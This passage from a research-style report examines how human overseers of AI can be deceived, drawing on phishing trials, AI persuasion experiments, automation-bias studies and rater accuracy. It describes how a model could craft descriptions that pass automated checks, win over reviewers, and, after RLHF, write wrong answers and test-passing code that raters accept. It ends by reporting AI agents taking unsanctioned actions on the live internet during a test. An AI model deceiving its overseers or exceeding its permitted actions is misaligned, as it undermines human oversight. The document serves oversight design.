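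Studies without a control group tend to show more benefit from training. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covered more than 2.9 million simulated phishing emails at six hospitals and found that employees were less likely to click after repeated campaigns. This is a correlation, so the cause is unclear. Staff may have learned to avoid phishing or to recognise their employer's tests, or the later emails may have been easier to spot.

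If training does work, much of its effect may come from the reminder rather than the lesson. *Content, Nudges and Incentives (2024)* tested 4,554 employees. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, those who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. This may be a reason for an AI company to spend less on courses about manipulation and more on changing what overseers see when they make a decision.

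### Warnings at the moment of decision

Lain and colleagues also tested warnings at the top of the simulated emails. People who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group that saw a short, generic warning clicked 1,427 times, or 64% less often. A longer warning that listed the suspicious features reduced clicks to 1,289, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Warnings had by far the biggest effect of anything the two large trials tested.

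This result probably overstates how much the warnings help. The company put them only on its own simulated emails, not on real messages that its filter found suspicious, so there were no false alarms and employees could learn to trust the warnings completely. In ordinary use, warnings are often wrong, and people who see too many of them pay less attention, as may have happened to Target's analysts.

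In AI oversight, a comparable warning might appear on a code change when an automatic check detects that the change does not match its description. The warning would reach the engineer before they made a decision. But a capable model might write descriptions that pass the check, and then no warning would appear. The trial shows that people respond to a warning once they have one, but producing the warning is harder.

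### Reporting

A large organisation is likely to employ someone who notices a deceptive email as well as someone who is easily fooled. The company that Lain and colleagues studied gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on the simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between eight and 25 reports, and that one would very probably arrive in the first five minutes.

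Employees kept using the button throughout the 15 months, and about two-thirds of their reports were accurate. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving IT staff to examine about 1.5 a day by hand. People who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 8% for those who mostly used one program. If AI companies see the same pattern, engineers will supply most of the warnings and labelers few, even though there are more labelers.

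The reports do not always come in time. At Rozema and Davis's firm, 17 of the email templates drew both reports and clicks. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. Security staff or software would have to read the report and act on it within that time.

Reporting rates differ widely between workplaces. When Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 16.8% reported the test email and 7.2% clicked on it. At the university Hydari and colleagues studied, 5.6% reported and 12.5% clicked. Employees there were also more consistent in whether they reported than in whether they clicked. Those who reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. A company may therefore depend on a few regular reporters and lose much of its protection when they leave.

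Feedback may encourage employees to report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. The company had randomised who was eligible for this feedback, but only people who had already spotted a malicious email could receive it, so part of the difference may come from existing differences between employees.

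These experiments largely treat employees as isolated individuals. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* describes a year-long simulation that divided participants into 30 groups, partly to stop colleagues in the same department from warning one another. This gives cleaner data, but in ordinary work, asking a colleague could be one of the best defences. Asking is less useful when a model misleads one person about one piece of work, because the colleague has received nothing similar to compare. Reporting should work best against a model that tries the same approach on many people.

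### Call-backs, rotation, tip lines and vetting

None of these phishing trials tested call-backs, in which the recipient of a request contacts the supposed sender on a number already known to be right. The case for call-backs is that they check the request through a channel the deceiver does not control. It also rests on attacks such as the one at Arup, where a check with head office exposed the fraud after the money had gone. The number has to come from a directory that the deceiver cannot edit, which may rule out one that an AI agent maintains.

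Call-backs are a good defence against false claims of approval because they confirm that a person made or approved a request. They don't confirm that the request is sensible, so they are a poor defence against false claims about the work itself. If a model has already misled the security lead, an administrator who phones the lead will hear a sincere confirmation.

The evidence on job rotation and tip lines comes mostly from studies of fraud. ACFE's surveys show smaller losses at organisations that rotate jobs or run a tip line, but these organisations may be better managed in other ways. In ACFE's 2020 report, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and about half of the tips came from employees. Those tips usually concerned a dishonest colleague. A tip line at an AI company would also have to invite reports about odd requests and explanations from models, including ones the person reporting has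 already accepted.

Rotating reviewers can raise the chance that at least one of them will be deceived. Suppose that 5% of reviewers would always believe a certain kind of false explanation and the others never would. A company that keeps one reviewer in a post has a 5% chance of having chosen a gullible one, whose errors would continue for as long as that reviewer stayed. If it rotates 20 reviewers through the post, the chance that at least one is gullible rises to 64%, but each stays only a short time, and a successor may notice what went wrong. Rotation therefore makes sense when the company can reverse the mistakes, as with many code changes, but not when a single approval could release the model weights.

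There is even less evidence that vetting contractors protects against deception, and background checks are not designed to identify people who are easy to mislead. The university figures suggest that phishing tests would not reliably identify them either, because passing one test does little to predict whether someone will pass the next. Limiting contractors' access is probably a better use of the same money, because it works whether the contractor is dishonest or deceived.

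### Whether clicking on an email resembles professional judgement

Opening a link takes a second and seems harmless, whereas an engineer reviewing a code change may spend an hour on it, with expert knowledge and the means to test it. Someone who carelessly clicks a link in a note about holiday policy could still be an excellent reviewer. A click also does not show that someone was fully deceived. In the campaigns where Braun and colleagues recorded what happened after the click, 43% of those who clicked went on to submit data. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies of highly specialised IT workers, such as software firms.

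The objection is right that neither 5.7% nor 13% estimates the chance that an AI engineer will approve a harmful change. The true figure could be much lower because the engineer is paying attention, or higher because the model's explanation is far more convincing than a mass email. The simulations were also fairly mild. Lain and colleagues' emails imitated broad campaigns rather than carefully researched attacks on individuals, and Rozema and Davis left out distressing subjects such as family emergencies.

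The objection is weaker for overseers whose work is fast and repetitive. An analyst who closes 200 alerts a day, an administrator who handles routine access requests and a labeler with a few minutes per comparison all make quick decisions on limited information, with other tasks waiting. Their work is more like clearing an inbox than like a specialist's study of one difficult case. An engineer may do both kinds of work in a day, spending an hour on the first code change and only glancing at the thirtieth.

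Comparisons within the trials are also safer to apply to AI oversight than the rates themselves. The trials found that a message can matter more than its reader, that advice given after a mistake changes little, and that a warning during the decision changes a lot. These findings come from people doing real jobs with their attention on something else, so they do not show how well a model can argue its case to someone who reads the whole argument and has time to reply.

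## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

A model that has proposed a code change can respond to an engineer's doubts for as long as the engineer raises them, unlike a phishing email, which is a single attempt and can't answer questions. Researchers have studied persuasion through conversation by having people talk to a model that argues for a particular opinion or choice.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

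*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

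The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
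| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the first competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who chose the issues for everyone, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, so it isn't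 exactly comparable with the other rows. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured whether people would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. The stake was small, but the result is relevant to oversight because an overseer's approval is also an action, and some of the same researchers had earlier found that AI's effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated.

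Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters little if the overseer has already approved something irreversible.

### More information, delivered faster

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI models to roughly human length and speed. The restricted AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

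The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of its warmth and company fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had suggested in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that AI persuades better because it expresses more conviction. But in the newer experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

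The information explanation is plausible but incomplete. The restriction made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, so we can't tell which change mattered more, and the groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. The restriction also removed only about 30% of the AI's effect, leaving it as persuasive as the best human group.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what it said was false. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong, and they can't check everything. Assuming two minutes per check, it would take over an hour to check 37 claims made in 14 minutes. A company could decide in advance which few facts an approval depends on and have the reviewer check only those. If the model chose the facts instead,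 it could pick only accurate ones.

### Shopping advice, warnings and hidden aims

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. People have no views on a book they have never heard of, though they may have firm ones on public policy. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, which most participants did not know. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

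| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

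Random choice would have produced about 20%, so the persuasive chatbot added 41 percentage points. The effect was half as large when the chatbot hid its aim. A model that has to avoid notice may therefore be less persuasive, so monitoring may have some value even when it detects no manipulation.

The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's effect by only about 14%, which could be chance. Political experiments have found a much larger benefit. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection.

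One possible reason for the difference is that a warned voter can rely on an existing opinion, while a warned shopper still has to choose a book and has little other information. The political warning also explained how a model might mislead, whereas a label mainly identifies a product. An engineer facing an unfamiliar code change may be more like the shopper. The effect of a warning may also fade with repetition, as with phishing warnings.

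Book sales were more strongly associated with how little the chatbot said in favour of the alternatives than with how much it praised the book, although the researchers did not randomise its tactics. A model's comparison of two fixes could mislead an engineer in the same way even if every sentence were true, so an accuracy check would miss the problem. Requiring the same tests and level of detail for each option would help more than checking accuracy.

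### Differences between subjects

Google DeepMind's nine studies of harmful manipulation, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, covered investments, public policy and health supplements. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one version they told it not to deceive anyone, and in the other they told it to use manipulative techniques. A comparison group read cards that were also one-sided. These are the shares of people who began on the opposite side and switched:

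| Subject | Read cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This does not show that people are harder to mislead about health. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, possibly because of its safety training. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually convincing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear evidence that the subject affects how AI compares with human persuaders, but it covered too few studies to rule out a difference.

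In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers told it to use them and 8.8% when they did not, but almost the same share of people switched sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Software that scans a model's messages for manipulative language could therefore miss much of its influence. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so if a company's labelers and engineers live in different places, a test on one group may not apply to the other.

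### Which features of an overseer's work researchers have tested

Expert persuaders did not match AI, but overseers need expertise in judging, and there is little evidence on how much that protects them. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge protects anyone. A well-informed voter also differs greatly from an engineer who has maintained the same system for five years. It is still an assumption that professional expertise gives strong protection.

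Among people who had recorded their opposition to the proposal before talking to a persuader, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Reviewers who write down their own assessment before reading the model's may therefore still change it, but a colleague can use the written record to question the change.

None of these experiments compared people in a hurry with people who had plenty of time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. The slowed AI was less persuasive, which fits that idea, but it also made fewer claims. These results don't establish that time pressure makes a tired analyst easier to persuade, though that is a reasonable assumption.

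Studies disagree on how much personal information helps persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues describe one earlier study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. A company's own model could know something more useful than a personality profile, such as which projects an engineer is worried about, but how much that would help it persuade the engineer is still unknown.

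The best test of repeated contact is somewhat reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

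The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, since it raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never saw it do so. An overseer would give a model far more opportunities, because they are there to discuss the model's work. But rarity does not fully explain the weak effect. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. The remarks were brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

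A model that explains a code change is closer to the open conversation, because it can argue at length about the point the engineer has to decide. The results are therefore more reassuring about a slow campaign of passing remarks than about a long explanation attached to an approval request. A short delay before approving may not help much, since in a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of a chatbot's effect on opinions of social media remained after three weeks.

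In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI became less persuasive over a series of questions, which they attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. People would not get that warning from a model that gave accurate advice for months and misled them once. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on longer relationships, from 770 Italian adults who held persuasive conversations with AI in four waves, but they were not supervising the model's work.

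### Whether the results carry over to staff

One reading is that AI has a general advantage in persuasion that should also work on employees. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy issues, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested was more persuasive on immigration than its human comparison. If the advantage comes from making more claims than a person can check, it should extend beyond politics. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it.

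The other reading is that members of the public make poor stand-ins for experts judging their own work. Most participants in these studies were paid online volunteers with little at stake. An engineer has to answer for an approval, has seen the model make mistakes, and can often run the code. An engineer who approves a change that deletes the monitoring logs has also made a clear error, while someone who changes their mind on a political question after 14 minutes may not have, because such questions have reasonable arguments on both sides.

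The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing this objection, because its questions had verifiable answers and participants earned money for getting them right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the answer it argued for 89% of the time when it was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For paid human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. Some people would have chosen wrong answers anyway, so 46% overstates the deception. People were clearly harder to persuade of wrong answers, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger on those answers. The rules banned web searches, so the quiz shows how people with an incentive to be right fare when they cannot check, whereas overseers usually can if they have the time.

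The second reading is therefore stronger for decisions that a test can settle, and the first is stronger for decisions that rest on judgement. An engineer may be hard to mislead about whether a program runs but much easier to mislead about whether a risk is acceptable, and access requests and release decisions often depend on that kind of judgement. Labelers resemble the participants most closely because they also make quick judgements online for pay, so the measured effects probably apply more directly to them than to anyone else in oversight.

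## Experiments on people who check AI output

In most of those experiments, the researchers told a model to persuade people. Overseers also accept mistakes from models that have no such instruction, because the output looks right. Researchers measure this by giving people AI output with known mistakes and counting how many of the mistakes they accept.

### Raters and convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its mistakes harder to spot. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer. They also hired ten engineering and computing students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups judged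 output from a small model before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The table shows how much of the wrong output they accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
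| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong output in those two settings. The model's accuracy barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, so they had not become lazier.

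In the programming task, the students mostly checked a program by running a few simple tests, and the training rewarded the model for passing such tests. The model learned to write programs that passed them but failed on harder inputs. Its programs also became more difficult to read, which made the students rely on their tests even more.

Rewarding a model for raters' approval can favour correct answers over convincing wrong ones. In an invented example, raters approve 80% of correct answers, 60% of well-argued wrong answers, 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 20% of "I don't know" answers. If the model can work out the correct answer, giving it gets the most approval, and training makes the model more accurate. If it can't, a well-argued wrong answer gets three times as much approval as "I don't know". The pressure to mislead is therefore strongest on questions that the model can't answer and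 the raters can't check.

Wen and colleagues may have accidentally trained their model on many such questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The critics fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and repeated the training in one of the three settings. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%.

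This criticism greatly weakens the 2024 study as evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about people less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Whatever led the trained model to write its wrong answers, people accepted about two-thirds of them when they had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of several thousand words. The critics also accept the general risk and say that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already led real products to mislead people.

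*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In one test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The results don't show how many people ended up with a false belief.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

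Some of the clearest tests of whether expert reviewers catch AI errors come from medicine, where a biopsy or several years of follow-up can establish the right answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

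| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between novices and veterans was almost 26 points when the suggestions were wrong, but less than three points when they were correct. An AI company that tests its reviewers mainly on accurate output could therefore conclude they are all equally good.

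These drops may not be the same size in ordinary work. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the system was simulated and had a high error rate. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done on their own.

A newer trial did make that comparison, using a commercial AI product. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examine 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the AI, a fall from ten cancers to five or six. The trial was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

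The same readers did better when the AI raised a false alarm. In 14 healthy cases where it had marked something suspicious, they cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, suggests that experience helps readers resist false alarms. When the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

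One possible explanation is that an expert can dismiss a false alarm by examining the spot it marks, but a missed cancer gives them no particular spot to examine. If so, an automatic code checker that wrongly reports no problems could harm an experienced engineer's review more than one that reports problems that aren't there.

Training in how to use AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other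 group, after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with faulty recommendations was about 28 points.

Experts don't always defer to AI. In a Swedish screening trial with about 55,000 women, an AI system served as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. The trade publication DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist alone, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The danger in this trial was that doctors would ignore a correct warning. An AI company that adds a model to its review process could face this problem or excessive deference, depending on whether reviewers treat the model as an authority or as a junior colleague.

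### Reviewing code and an agent's actions

Software reviewers have an advantage over radiologists because they can run the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six Python tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could write their own tests, and the instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

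Participants seldom knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Requiring reviewers to ask for a second opinion when they felt unsure would have caught few of these mistakes. Skill predicted success better than confidence did. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

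Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may not help much. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but some sections were labelled as written by a model. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled sections, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more detailed inspection. The experiment did not measure how many defects the reviewers found, so the extra time may still have been useful.

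An agent also takes actions that never appear in the finished code, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, which is not a significant difference. Only a fifth of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

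Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The figures are self-reported, and careful people may be more willing to admit a lapse. Still, a company that measures only the quality of its code review could overlook the actions developers approve while an agent is working.

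Studies in 2026 also found that people were poor at spotting sabotaged research, even with help from AI.

### Volume, time pressure and false alarms

AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people. Reviewers also have more code to read, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

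Companies can also use AI to review the code, but someone then has to read the AI's comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. The changes took longer on average to close.

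False alarms can take up most of a reviewer's time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reports that volunteers who maintain free software receive large numbers of AI-written reports about supposed security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 were legitimate. An official at the Open Source Security Foundation mentioned two to eight hours of work per report. If both estimates apply to the same project, a maintainer spends at least 40 to 160 hours for each real flaw. Stenberg stopped accepting reports through his reward programme for a month, which would have kept out genuine reports too.

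These estimates cover the time maintainers lose, but not whether tired maintainers also make worse judgements. The NHS trial measured time more precisely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. At that rate, a reader would get through 144 unmarked cases in an hour, or about 106 heavily marked ones. An analyst with a fixed shift and a growing queue would have to make up the extra time, probably by spending less on each alert.

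Spending more time is associated with better checking, but the link is hard to interpret. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after finding it. Time alone is also not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice.

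None of these studies randomly assigned some reviewers a longer queue or more false alarms than others, so a company can't use them to estimate how much accuracy it would gain by halving an analyst's workload. Frequent false alarms plausibly make people dismiss real ones, and the ignored alerts at Target fit this idea, but the size of the effect in AI oversight is unknown.

### Checks, time and feedback in each role

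The six roles differ in how thoroughly the person can check a judgement, how much time they have to do so, and whether they ever find out when they are wrong. The entries below are inferences from how the jobs work.

| Role | Can they check against a known answer? | Time for one decision | Do they learn of their mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | Sometimes, for facts and code | Usually minutes | Rarely |
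| Red-teamers and outside evaluators | Yes for a failure they can reproduce, no for one they never found | Days or weeks | Sometimes, after release |
| Researchers and engineers who approve work | Partly, by running tests | Seconds to hours | Quickly if something breaks |
| On-call engineers and security analysts | Partly, from logs | Usually minutes | If the problem returns |
| Access administrators | Yes for identity, no for whether the access is needed | Usually minutes | If someone notices misuse |
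| Executives and boards | Seldom | Days, mostly with other people's summaries | Late, if at all |

Engineers look best placed to catch mistakes, but only those that cause a visible failure. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed every automatic check, and a change that weakened monitoring without causing a visible failure might pass too. To access administrators, a wrongly granted permission looks the same as a correct one until somebody misuses it, so every unnoticed mistake seems to confirm that their judgement is sound.

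Feedback may improve people's checking, at least for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions between the two rounds of the experiment. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the increase. Visible failures seemed to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may be enough to make people check less carefully, though these numbers are small.

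Labelers and analysts may go months without this kind of feedback. A company could provide it by slipping a few items with known answers into their work, such as a faulty program for a labeler or a staged incident for an analyst, and telling them soon afterwards how they did. The items would have to be as convincing as the model's real mistakes, because obvious ones would teach people to catch only obvious mistakes.

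### When pooling ratings removes errors

A company can limit the effect of labelers' random errors, which are common, by pooling many ratings and auditing a sample of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received scores across the entire scale. Averaging *n* independent ratings divides the typical random error by √*n*, so 100 ratings reduce it to a tenth.

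Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. According to the same paper, the order in which people see answers can affect their ratings. If everyone sees answer A first and the first answer gets a small advantage, averaging a million ratings will preserve that advantage. If the company shuffles the order for each rater, A and B each get the advantage about half the time, and averaging cancels it out. A company can deal with some shared errors this way once it knows about them.

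Shuffling can't help when the answer itself misleads people. A majority vote then improves on individual raters only if a typical rater is right more than half the time. In Wen and colleagues' first setting, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training, and a majority of 25 independent raters with that error rate would accept about 18%. After training, raters accepted 65.1%, so the majority would accept about 94%, and a larger panel would accept even more.

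This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally convincing. In practice, some fool more people than others, as with phishing emails, so pooling would reject the answers that fool few people and approve those that fool nearly everyone. The errors in the experiment also seem to be shared across evaluators. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, became less accurate after the model's training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

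Pooling judgements can work very well when each person has the means to judge. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from the combined judgements of groups of three to five people with no time limit. Readers who did have a time limit did badly when marked against that key.

Giving all the raters the same AI assistant can lead them to make the same errors. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), ChatGPT's reviews missed more than half of the problems that the researchers had planted in the code. Developers who read one of these reviews before writing their own found almost no planted problems that it hadn't listed. Ten developers working this way would therefore find few more of the planted problems than one would.

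An auditor who gets the same answer and the same three minutes as the labeler will also accept many of the same mistakes, and will report that the labelers are doing well. An auditor with the original source, a full set of tests or several hours can find mistakes the labelers missed. If errors are common, the auditor doesn't need to check many items. When 10% of the approved answers are wrong, a careful audit of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong answer. When only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 5%. A company with a small audit budget should therefore spend it on the subjects where labelers are least able to check an answer, because training is most likely to reward convincing mistakes there.

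## What AI systems have done to people in tests and in use

Researchers who study persuasion or error-checking usually decide in advance what the model will argue or which mistakes people will see, so their results can't show whether a model would mislead someone without being told to. Better evidence comes from simulations in which the model chooses its own actions, and from a few cases involving real people. The most serious of these cases happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

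### The AISI incident

AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Seven models made 122 attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in ten of these attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, affecting real people and organisations.

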